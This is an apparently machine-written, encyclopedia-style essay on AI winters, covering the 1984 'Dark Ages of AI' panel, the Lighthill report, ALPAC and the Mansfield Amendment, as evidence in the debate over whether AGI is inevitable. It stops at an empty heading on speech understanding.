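# AI winters and abandoned AI programmes as evidence against the inevitability of AGI

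## The claim that AGI is inevitable and the argument from AI winters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Many people who build AI, and many who fear it, believe AGI is inevitable. More than once, however, governments and companies have invested heavily in AI, then lost patience and withdrawn. Researchers call the periods of low funding that followed "AI winters". Critics of the inevitability claim argue that, because earlier efforts collapsed, nothing guarantees that the present one will succeed, and that people remain free to give it up.

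Neither "AGI" nor "AI winter" has a settled meaning. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) require AGI only to match or surpass human intelligence "across a range of different tasks", which is a lower bar than nearly all tasks. A prediction that AGI will arrive by a given year therefore has no definite meaning until its author specifies a definition. Fortune's *A.I. keeps on trucking despite threats of a long and cold winter* (2021) defines an AI winter as a period when government and business cut their AI investments because the technology has disappointed them. An archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, instead describes a collapse in how officials and venture capitalists perceive AI, and adds that the field kept producing useful technology throughout. Here, an AI winter means a period after a boom when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply, whether or not research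 stops.

### The worst case of 1984

The phrase was already in circulation in 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence met in Austin, Texas. AI was booming. Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, describes a conference that had begun to feel like a trade show, in a job market where a few months' experience of AI was enough to earn a good living. Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, opened a panel there called "The Dark Ages of AI". Researchers who had been around for more than a few years were deeply uneasy, he told the audience, because they feared that expectations had risen too high. He then sketched a worst case, which appeared in print a year later in the panel's transcript, McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), *The Dark Ages of AI*. Suppose that five years on:

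- The Strategic Computing Initiative, a large programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, collapses because its self-driving vehicles fail to roll.
- Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state-backed plan for a new kind of computer, goes nowhere, and the Japanese government gets out of computing at once.
- Every AI start-up fails.
- Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all the other big companies lose interest.
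- After a backlash, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI.
- Researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

McDermott said that some people called this condition "AI Winter", after nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He did not think an AI winter, or even a milder version of it, was likely, but he wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public so that it stayed unlikely.

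His panellists disagreed about how this could happen. Roger Schank, also of Yale, expected the trouble to start with big business. He said large firms were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. He predicted that these groups would disappoint and that company presidents would then complain to the Secretary of Defense about the millions they had wasted. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted this account. He argued that people whose expectations fail mostly become better informed, and will try again if a reasonable share of systems turn out to be useful. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among companies but steady public money, because he thought government funding was hard to start but tended to continue once started. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought there might be an "AI dusk", which he rather welcomed.

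Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the scenario was unfolding just as Drew McDermott had outlined it. McDermott had described the scenario accurately but misjudged how likely it was, and DARPA's own representative misjudged how long the funding would last. One panel is a small sample, but its members were among the best-placed people in the field, and their confidence that sponsors would stay was misplaced.

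### Three claims in one word

"Inevitable" covers at least three different claims about AGI, and evidence that sinks one of them can leave another untouched.

*Eventual inevitability* is the claim that somebody will build AGI at some time, however late. No AI winter can count against this claim, which is compatible with a pause of any finite length. A permanent obstacle would count against it, such as proof that only biological brains can be intelligent (a view that Fisher and Severini attribute to the philosopher John Searle), human extinction before AGI is built, or a prohibition that never lapses. The claim is hard to refute because it commits its holder to so little. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, complains that the word covers the entire future of humanity, a timescale on which almost anything will happen, including extinction. Borretti writes mostly about superintelligence,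 meaning AI far more capable than people, but the point also applies to AGI. It is a fallacy to conclude that because AGI will come some day, we may as well build it today.

*Dated inevitability* is the claim that AGI will certainly exist by a stated year or within a stated number of years. Borretti calls this "n-inevitable", where *n* is the number of years, so someone might call AGI 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. (Borretti rejects both, largely because so few companies can push the frontier forward.) The claim is false if the deadline passes without AGI, but a critic can challenge it sooner. Suppose the remaining work would take *m* years if nothing went wrong. Then AGI is *n*-inevitable only if no interruption that could realistically occur would last longer than *n* − *m* years. With four years of work left and a deadline ten years off, AGI could still arrive on time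 after a five-year lull, but not after a twenty-year one. The length of past winters therefore matters a good deal to claims of dated inevitability, but much less to an ordinary forecast. Someone who gives AGI a 70 per cent chance within ten years has already left room for a winter.

*Unstoppability* is the claim that no decision by governments, companies or the public could prevent AGI. Evidence against it would be a case where people could have continued developing a technology but chose to stop, and nobody else took it up. AI winters fit this description only partly. Sponsors did choose to stop funding AI, but they did so because the results disappointed them, and a believer in unstoppability can reply that nobody abandons a technology that works.

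There are other ways for one of these claims to be true while another is false. AGI might be certain to arrive by 2035 because no government will ever try to prevent it, even though one could. Or AGI might prove too hard to build, even though a ban on it would be impossible to enforce.

Fisher and Severini sort the people in this debate by how sure they are. "Transformationalists" expect continued AI development to change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists think this is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. The strong position goes back to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. In 1983 he published the first assertion that a technological singularity, a point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow, was inevitable. Vinge held that we could be more certain of the outcome than of how it would come about. Fisher and Severini's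 example of the weak position is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks a "posthuman" future depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thinks both are probable but neither is guaranteed. Weak sceptics make their own forecasts with different growth curves, while strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology that far ahead.

Winters trouble the strong transformationalist most. A weak one can absorb them by shading a probability down or moving a date back.

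### The case for inevitability

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has given the shortest version of the claim that AGI is inevitable. In the summer of 2019, days after Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, he had dinner with Cade Metz of the New York Times, whose account also ran in the NZ Herald (2023). Altman compared OpenAI's ambition to the Manhattan Project and paraphrased Robert Oppenheimer, who led it, as saying "Technology happens because it is possible." The implied argument is that if people can build something and stand to gain enough from it, somebody will, and one party's restraint only changes who gets there first. By 2021 Altman was calling the future that exponential progress would bring "unstoppable". Metz also reports that OpenAI's contracts with its investors reserved the board's right to shut the technology down at any time, which is consistent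 with Altman's view only if AGI would still be built after OpenAI stopped.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who is writing a book on the race to build superintelligence, has a good reply to the maxim in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). Lovely notes that the computing power needed to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, existed more than a decade before OpenAI trained it, but nobody had known whether it was worth doing. Oppenheimer's own example, the atomic bomb, is also weaker than it looks. The historian Philip Zelikow thinks it is unclear when, or possibly even if, anyone would have built one had the United States not done so during the Second World War. But OpenAI did eventually train GPT-2, so that example weakens the maxim as a guide to when a technology will arrive and leaves it more or less intact as a claim about the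 long run.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, offers the mechanism best suited to answering the argument from winters. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that any single method follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow, then fast, then levels off as the method exhausts its potential. A new method then takes over and growth resumes. Kurzweil counts five such methods in computing since the 1890 US census: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines and found that it doubled every three years before 1950 and about every year by the time he wrote.

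Kurzweil accompanies the argument with a small model, in which $V$ is the power of computers per unit of cost and $W$ is the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, $V = c_1 W$, and that computers help to produce new knowledge, $dW/dt = c_2 V$. Together these give $dW/dt = c_1 c_2 W$, which is exponential growth. He then adds $N$, the amount people spend on computing, so that $dW/dt = c_2 N V$. If $N$ also grows exponentially, the *rate* of growth rises exponentially.

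Spending, $N$, is an input to the equations, and Kurzweil assumes that it will grow because people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. In an AI winter the reverse happens, and disappointed funders withdraw their money. Kurzweil's best defence is that $N$ stands for spending on all computing, and many customers bought computing for purposes other than AI. The curve he plotted for the twentieth century keeps rising through the AI winters and gets steeper. In a passage that the Wikipedia article quotes, he complains that many observers still thought the AI winter was "the end of the story" when thousands of AI applications were by then in use in every industry.

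That defence supports the claim that the hardware will arrive, but not that AGI will. Kurzweil concedes that computing power on the scale of the human brain is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. AGI also needs software, much of which he expected to get by reverse-engineering the brain. Even so, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly claimed that by 2029 an AI will do everything a human being can do, with the singularity to follow by 2045. So Kurzweil holds both dated and eventual inevitability, and an argument about the long succession of S-curves supports the eventual claim much better.

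Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, does not accept the succession. He thinks the supposed exponential is just the middle of one large S-curve. But it is hard to tell from the steep part of a curve where the top will be. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent of people, whereas Fisher and Severini put American use today at about 92 per cent and rising.

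Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division, makes a more social-scientific argument in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023). As Fisher and Severini read it, the book sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes explains it by demand, falling production costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. Both accounts end in runaway growth that people will find almost impossible to control. Fisher and Severini object that Suleyman treats "technology" as a single being with its own fate. Their objection applies to the claim that growth is a property of technology. The account based on incentives is an ordinary causal claim, and the AI winters are a fair test of it because they show what the incentives did when results were poor.

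Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a Silicon Valley movement that wants AI development to go faster, takes the inevitability claim furthest. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the pseudonymous Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. They say that life does this well, that intelligent life does it better, and that capitalism is a form of intelligence that steers resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. They conclude that physics favours futures with more intelligence, and that attempts to control so chaotic a system from the top will fail. Lovely quotes the conclusion about "technocapital" in the movement's manifesto: "This engine cannot be stopped." Michelle Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes the same line and the manifesto's insistence that "going back is not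 an option".

The notes are less confident than the manifesto. They warn that over-regulation "slows down progress" and urge readers to work directly on speeding it up, which would make little sense if nobody could affect it. Lovely asks why anyone who thinks AGI is inevitable should bother to persuade people of it. Even if a tendency does hold over cosmic time, it does not determine what happens on one planet this century. Borretti adds that the same trend lines can be extended equally well to several mutually exclusive futures, including human enhancement and mind uploading, so they cannot show that superintelligent machines are the future we will get.

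Another argument for inevitability rests on competition rather than physics. Vinge added this to his list of causes in 1993, arguing that with so much to gain, people would stop at nothing to be first. Fisher and Severini reverse the argument, writing that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is.

### The argument from winters

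Ewan Morrison, a novelist, made the opposing case in an essay for the website UnHerd in August 2025. Set out as steps, the argument of Morrison (2025) runs roughly as follows:

1. Those who call AI unstoppable rely on a picture of unbroken exponential growth, which leads through large language models (the technology behind chatbots) to AGI and beyond.
2. AI has not grown like that. Funding and research froze twice, each time because results fell far short of promises.
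3. The present boom has the same ingredients: grandiose claims, market frenzy and a failure to deliver.
4. Societies have abandoned other celebrated technologies, such as Concorde and human cloning, when they proved too expensive or too dangerous.
5. So the current attempt at AGI may be another dead end, and people can put AI back on the shelf if it fails them.

The first two steps seriously weaken the case for smooth progress, but they weaken Kurzweil's case less because his theory includes plateaus. The comparison with the present boom has held up worst. Morrison wrote that the hopes placed in scaling and reasoning had "all failed". A year later Borretti, who also denies that any of this is inevitable, wrote that within five years AI had gone from barely stringing a sentence together to "autonomous cybercrime". AI can now do enough that a third winter, if one came, would need some other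 cause than the technology not working.

The conclusion also conflates the claim that AI *may* be a dead end, which concerns feasibility and funding, with the claim that people *can* shelve it, which concerns power. Morrison's history of AI supports the first claim. The second rests almost entirely on the other technologies, and his opening example is a strange choice because London's electric cabs, which vanished within two years of their launch in 1897, came back in 2019.

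Morrison dates the first winter to roughly 1974 to 1980 and the second to roughly 1998 to 2005. His dates for the second differ greatly from the usual account, in which the bust began in the late 1980s. Haigh writes that DARPA dropped its flagship vehicle project at the end of 1987 and that the slump lasted two decades, with mentions of AI in a large body of English-language books still falling in 2010. By Haigh's account, Morrison starts the second winter about ten years late and makes it about a third of its actual length. Correcting this helps Morrison's argument, because many dated predictions could still come true after a seven-year pause but not after a twenty-year one. However, Haigh also argues that the 1970s were a time of steady growth for AI researchers and that the "first AI winter" never happened.

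Lovely reaches a conclusion close to Morrison's without mentioning AI winters. He cites deliberate restraint by biologists, who halted and then regulated experiments on recombinant DNA, and by governments, which gave up most of the world's roughly three dozen nuclear weapons programmes. In these cases people held back from something that worked, or that they had good reason to think would work, because they feared the consequences. The cases are therefore far better evidence than the winters against the claim that AGI is unstoppable. Of the two, however, only the winters are evidence about whether investors would sit through ten years of disappointing AI. Lovely grants that if humanity lasts for many millennia, nobody can know that it will never build AGI. He disputes the message he hears from the industry that AGI is imminent and resistance is futile.

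### Delay and derailment

Historians can read a collapse in AI funding as a *delay*, which postponed a goal that people later took up again, or as a *derailment*, which permanently ended a line of work or changed its goal. The same collapse can be both. A government might permanently close a laboratory and end work on its method, while other people pursue the larger goal with other methods and achieve it late.

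Which reading is right depends on what would have happened without the collapse, which is hard to establish. If the abandoned method could never have led to AGI, more years of funding would have achieved very little, and the collapse may have barely delayed progress towards it. The collapse may even have freed talented people to work on something better. If the method was sound and only lacked money or faster computers, the collapse did delay progress.

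The readings also have different implications for inevitability. A long enough delay refutes the claim that AGI will arrive by a particular date, but not the claim that it will arrive eventually. If a method is derailed and someone funds the next one, that is what Kurzweil's theory predicts. It would be much stronger evidence against his theory if the goal itself were derailed and nobody returned to it.

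Most of the history involves two methods. Symbolic AI uses symbols, rules and logic that people write by hand. To build a program that diagnoses infections, for example, a programmer interviews doctors and turns their knowledge into explicit rules, which the program uses to reason to a conclusion. A neural network is a program of many simple connected units. It learns the strengths of the connections from data, adjusting them until its answers improve, instead of following handwritten rules. Symbolic AI dominated the field during the booms and busts of the twentieth century. Haigh finds that the major textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s dealt with nothing else, and that one from 1983 dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is the basis of AI today. The effort behind it began in the 1980s, when "AI" had come to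 mean symbolic AI, so the people who kept it going did much of their work under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

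## The Lighthill report and British AI funding, 1972–1983

Accounts of a "first AI winter" in the 1970s usually begin with a report that Sir James Lighthill, professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, wrote in 1972 for the Science Research Council (SRC), the main public funder of university science in Britain. Lighthill divided AI research into three categories and supported two of them, although he is often said to have wanted all AI funding to end. He rejected the category whose long-term goal was a general-purpose intelligent program, so the case bears on AGI more directly than a cut to all AI research would have.

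### Why the council wanted a report

By the early 1970s the Science Research Council (SRC) was receiving more and more AI grant applications, from fields as far apart as engineering and biology. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted the opinion of someone outside AI. Researchers at Edinburgh, where Donald Michie had founded Britain's oldest AI group, were also pressing for a DEC-10, the American computer that most US AI researchers used. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council seems to have worried about costs.

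The historian Jon Agar, in *What is science for?* (2020), quotes an earlier study by James Fleck, who found that Michie's laboratory annoyed Edinburgh departments with heavier teaching loads because of its concentration of talent, its publicity and its light teaching duties. The Edinburgh researchers also quarrelled among themselves. Lighthill later blamed "difficulties" at Edinburgh for the departure of two of the group's best-known scientists, Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins.

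Historians differ on how far the council had made up its mind in advance. Agar, who studied both Lighthill's and Michie's papers, finds that the SRC gave early guidance on an apparently independent report. Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. He writes that the council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

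The council may not have needed to influence Lighthill much. Agar argues that Lighthill's criticisms follow from a principle he held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill had run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, and one obituary says he held back his founding paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. If the council wanted a sceptical view of research into intelligence for its own sake, it could have guessed what he would write.

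He worked fast. An estimate of his expenses in the archive comes to thirty-nine days at £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in all.

### Three categories, two of them worth funding

The SRC published the survey in 1973 together with replies from four scientists, as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*. Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose:

- Category A, "advanced automation", aims to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading printed characters, translating, assembling products or working out a molecule's structure from laboratory data.
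- Category C, computer-based study of the central nervous system, builds models of the brain and mind that researchers can compare with experiments.
- Category B, the "bridge" between them, builds robots and programs that imitate human abilities such as coordinating hand and eye, conversing or solving puzzles, without doing a useful job. The letter also stood for "building robots".

Lighthill thought A and C had clear aims and respectable if disappointing results. Each also fit naturally within other fields, A in computing and control engineering and C in psychology and neurobiology. AI was a single field only if B linked the two, and B had to be justified by what it contributed to them. He found that it contributed little. Robots took a great deal of computer time to tell everyday objects apart, and chess programs, after twenty-five years of work, played at the level of a decent English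 county club player.

Lighthill concluded that programs worked in a narrow field when people had put a lot of knowledge about that field into them, and failed when they were meant to be general. A general-purpose program, which he called the "coveted long-term goal" of AI, seemed to him "as remote as ever". He expected that over the next twenty-five years A and C would drift apart and B would lose first its prestige and then its funding.

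In a 1964 study of British computing, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a "bridge" between them, marked with a question mark. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken the map he used against Michie from this diagram, directly or indirectly.

### Combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments, which he called the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs of the time solved problems by search, trying different sequences of steps until one reached the goal. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 10 choices at each step, there are 10 billion sequences after 10 steps.

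If each step of a search offers ten choices, a ten-step search has 10 billion possible paths, which a computer checking a million paths a second gets through in just under three hours. A twelve-step search takes the same computer eleven and a half days, and a twenty-step search takes about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. This is why Lighthill wrote that the combinatorial explosion rapidly cancelled out any gain in computer power.

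Programmers dealt with the exponential growth in possible paths by having programs skip most of them. They used heuristics, which are rules of thumb for picking out promising steps, and also exact shortcuts. In a two-player game, for example, a method called alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot change the choice of move. If the program happens to consider the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 200,000 of 10 billion final positions. The number it must examine still grows exponentially with search depth, but with half the exponent.

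Lighthill objected to heuristics because they came from people. In chess programs, he wrote, the intelligence came from the programmer's formula for judging positions, and the machine added speed. If every new subject needed its own human expertise, success in one would do little for the next, and researchers in category B would have no general science of intelligence to discover.

### Which objections held up

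Lighthill's diagnosis of the programs of 1972 was largely right. Haigh recounts that AI researchers applied the new theory of computational complexity to their problems and found that the key ones in planning, learning and reasoning were hard in a precise mathematical sense, so methods worked in some cases and not in others. Lighthill also doubted that anyone could extend Terry Winograd's celebrated program, which conversed about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, to a much wider range of subjects, and nobody did so with Winograd's methods.

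His forecast did well too. Scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill sided with those who thought general learning systems with large stores of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and none appeared. Even IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on fast search and a largely human-designed formula for judging positions, much as Lighthill had described. He declined to speculate beyond 2000, so his report is no evidence against AGI in the long run.

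Lighthill was wrong wherever he mistook the limits of existing methods for the limits of machines. He thought recognising handwriting was "completely out of reach" and expected little of machine translation. Computers now do both routinely, because they learn from examples. Lighthill did consider learning, but he thought a machine could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. He also saw some promise in neural networks, the distant ancestors of today's AI, but as theories of the brain. He therefore put them in category C, which he wanted the council to support.

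### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote the longest of the published replies. He argued that B should stand for basic research, with its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour in any machine or animal. He also argued that robots were scientifically useful, because researchers had not realised how messy real images are, or how much people tidied problems before giving them to a program, until they connected a computer to a camera. AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and Sutherland thought Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could ever control it was close to an act of faith.

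Michie complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers and had listed them in his acknowledgements only because he had read their work. He also implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robots. Michie described robots as equipment for testing theories, like wind tunnels. He argued that aerodynamics is the bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight, and that nobody would give that role to the building of wind tunnels. The comparison was well suited to Lighthill, an expert on fluid flow, but Michie conceded that AI's equivalent of aerodynamics was still primitive.

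The other two respondents mostly took Lighthill's side. Longuet-Higgins, still at Edinburgh, valued AI mainly for what it could reveal about human thought, but he had some sympathy with Sutherland's defence of basic work. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with the report. He identified the central question, which was whether there were general principles for using heuristics across many subjects. If there were, Category B made sense. Needham could name one, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael about when a guided search is sure to find the shortest route, but he doubted there was much more to find. He also warned that it would be "disastrous" to conclude that AI was bad and deserved no support.

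The BBC then televised a debate on the findings at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill faced Michie, Gregory and John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy argued that the three categories left out AI's main business, the study of information and problem solving in their own right, whether in brains or machines. A chess player, he wrote, has to look ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". Lighthill had praised the conventional engineering that landed airliners automatically. McCarthy replied that it worked because the runway was straight, clear and equipped with radio, and that landing on a dirt strip with cows on it would need AI.

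McCarthy acknowledged that the field had problems. He wrote that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining how the program worked. He also said that others had invented a supposedly universal scheme for intelligence and then published predictions that failed. He was over-optimistic himself, and lost a £250 bet that chess programs would improve by 1978.

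Lighthill's critics made the stronger case on whether category B was a legitimate subject, but they had much less to tell a funder who wanted to know when it would produce results. Sutherland, its warmest defender among the respondents, wrote that Britain had little first-class basic AI research and that much of the British work was seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He thought the council could not profitably spend a large sum, such as £1 million, straight away. He wanted it to give generous support for five to seven years to any individual who proved capable of good work, and to provide a DEC-10 for them to use. Michie rejected this low opinion of British research, but such open disagreement among the field's defenders gave the council an easy excuse for caution.

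### What Britain cut and when it paid again

Lighthill gave the SRC no costed recommendations and left decisions about projects to its boards. The published version of his report omits all his comments on particular British research, so readers cannot learn from it what he advised about Edinburgh. A panel of computer professionals had also advised the council to give machine intelligence special encouragement. American researchers wrote to Flowers in May and June 1973, including eleven who signed a joint letter.

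The usual account is that the government then ended support for AI in most British universities. The overview that accompanies the online edition of the symposium, however, describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the SRC, which lasted almost a decade, but adds that research continued. It gives no sum for the cut, so claims about the depth of the British winter rest more on recollection than on budgets. The amounts were probably small by American standards, since Michie put the American effort at no less than twenty times the British one.

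The best-documented loss is Michie's. Agar quotes a letter of November 1982 in which Lighthill maintained that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", while Michie "moved to the sidelines" and, that year, accepted early retirement. Lighthill was not a neutral witness to his report's effects, but even his critics could agree that AI at Edinburgh survived. Fleck records that Michie liked projects with industrial uses and helped to launch a company to sell his department's software, so sidelining him was odd by Lighthill's own test of practical value.

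British funding for AI returned in the early 1980s. In September 1982 the Science and Engineering Research Council, formerly the SRC, held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The council accepted the findings, which became part of the government's Alvey programme for computing. A month later Needham, who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a paper recommending a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh.

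### Was there a general winter?

If the Lighthill report had set off a wider winter, AI should have lost people as well as grants. Haigh looked for such a decline in the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the US-based Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after the years usually considered the worst, it had 3,500. It had grown by about 23 per cent a year since 1973, faster than before the report. Between 1969 and 1978, SIGART grew more than fivefold while the ACM as a whole grew by less than half, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Haigh also finds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s.

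These figures are good evidence against a general loss of interest, but much weaker evidence about funding. A student who joined to read the bulletin counts the same as a professor whose laboratory had just lost its main contract, and if the number of researchers triples while total grant funding stays level, each has a third as much to spend. Haigh accepts that people at the few famous laboratories may have suffered, and suggests that the field came to remember their bad years as everyone's because they gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. The membership of an American-based society is also weak evidence about Britain, where the loss of confidence was real.

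Haigh also doubts that the Lighthill report caused any changes that did occur abroad. The US Congress restricted military funding of research in the same year, for unrelated reasons.

Britain plausibly had an AI winter in the 1970s, but there was no global one, at least in terms of interest in the field. Anyone who cites the Lighthill report as proof of a global AI winter is generalising from a single country.

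Even in Britain, AI research was partly delayed and partly diverted. The council funded AI again after about ten years, but for "knowledge-based" systems, programs that depended on a store of knowledge about their subject. Lighthill had said that this sort of program worked, and in 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

The case shows that a sponsor can lose faith in the general goal of AI because of a short report, and that researchers' assurances may not change its mind. This is evidence against the assumption that AI funding must keep growing. It hardly weakens the claim that AGI is unstoppable, because a single sponsor made the decision and reversed it within about a decade, and researchers elsewhere could continue in the meantime. Most of the world's AI research depended on American agencies, so only they could have caused a general halt.

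## Machine translation and speech recognition lose US government support, 1966–1976

US agencies stopped funding two of AI's larger goals within about ten years, though they never halted AI research as a whole. They largely abandoned machine translation after 1966, and in 1976 DARPA stopped funding speech understanding for a time. Phones can now translate and recognise speech, so the two cases show that a goal can still be reached after its main sponsor withdraws.

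### The ALPAC report

By 1963 the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about a decade, mainly in the hope of reading Russian science. That October the foundation's director, on behalf of all three, asked the National Academy of Sciences for independent advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, which published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966).

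The committee thought an agency could justify such research either as good science relevant to its mission or as a likely source of early savings or better performance. It found that sponsors had mostly funded the work for the second reason, so it judged machine translation largely on its practical value.

The US Air Force ran the main working system, at its Foreign Technology Division in Ohio. A computer translated Russian into rough English, which people then corrected. This cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, against $40 for the division's own human translators and $33 for outside contractors. Another government office, the Joint Publications Research Service, charged only $16 per 1,000 English words for human translation. English translations of Russian texts tend to be longer than the originals, but not by enough to close that gap, and the $36 left out overheads and the cost of the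 computer. Better software could have saved only part of the money, because recomposition, or assembling the final pages, took 40 per cent of the cost. That was about $14 per 1,000 words, nearly as much as the Joint Publications Research Service charged for the whole job.

For quality, ALPAC relied on a 1965 study that gave people the same Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, the computer's raw output and the corrected output. Readers did worse with both machine versions than with the human one:

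| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Readers could evidently understand some of the raw translations, but with difficulty. In a Russian article on space biology, the Air Force system turned "cells of different tissues" into "cages of different fabrics". The committee also printed sentences from a famous 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM, and pointed out that they read better than the output of ten years later. The demonstration had used simple, selected text.

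ALPAC found no shortage of translators for machines to relieve. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, and had spent about $20 million over ten years trying to mechanise it.

This was the committee's strongest argument in 1966 but its weakest in the long run, because the committee measured demand at the prices people then paid. Government scientists had asked for five times as many translations as one free programme could supply. The committee dismissed this because, it said, demand for almost anything free is insatiable. Free translation of text that nobody would pay a person to translate has since become one of the main uses of machine translation.

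The committee did not call machine translation impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would become feasible some day but thought a machine would first have to "understand" what it was translating. The committee recommended funding computational linguistics, which it said agencies should judge as science, and practical aids for human translators, such as automatic glossaries. In a German military test, translators without such a glossary took on average 66 per cent longer than those with one.

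Some people foresaw that sponsors would notice only the report's criticism. Before publication, Pierce had to write a separate statement asking for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, for fear that the report alone would end support for that field too. The danger was real because, as Hutchins (1996) observes, most funded research on language processing at the time was in practice devoted to full-scale machine translation.

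Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that American funding for machine translation then dried up. It did not end at once, since Nelson (1967) reported in Science that a few US institutions still had projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Pangeanic, a translation company, adds Wayne State University to the list and considers the report's impact exaggerated in some respects.

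### The Mansfield Amendment

Accounts of why US funding for AI tightened in the 1970s often blame the Mansfield Amendment, a restriction on military research named after Senator Mike Mansfield. Haigh dates it to 1973, the year Lighthill's report on British AI came out. The statutes show that it took effect earlier and lasted less time than this suggests.

Congress enacted the restriction on 19 November 1969, as section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969). It barred spending on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". People usually quote this strict wording, but it applied only to funds authorised by that act, for the fiscal year ending on 30 June 1970. On 7 October 1970 Congress adopted a much looser test in section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970). A project now needed only a "potential relationship" to a military function,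 in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. The looser test covered defence money authorised by "this or any other Act".

Even in that year the rule hardly affected DARPA, then called ARPA. Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, to check how the Pentagon had applied it. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, sent to him in June 1970, reports that the army, navy and air force reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434, including one on preventing tooth decay. The disqualified projects due money that year accounted for about 2 per cent of the research budget. ARPA disqualified none of its projects, though the auditors doubted some of its choices, such as keeping a project of nearly $9.6 million to build computer tools for behavioural scientists.

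ARPA's director told Congress that he had already reviewed every project for military significance in late 1967 and early 1968, and that the amendment had mainly added a requirement to put the justifications in writing. His account may understate the amendment's influence, since an audit can't count proposals that researchers never submitted. But in 1971, after the amendment, the agency began one of the most ambitious AI programmes it had yet funded.

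The decisions of DARPA's managers, which required no new law, explain more of the loss of support than legislation does. DARPA lists George Heilmeier as its director from 1975 to 1977. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, he was the first prominent example of a director who took a narrow view of what was useful to the armed services.

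### Five years of speech understanding

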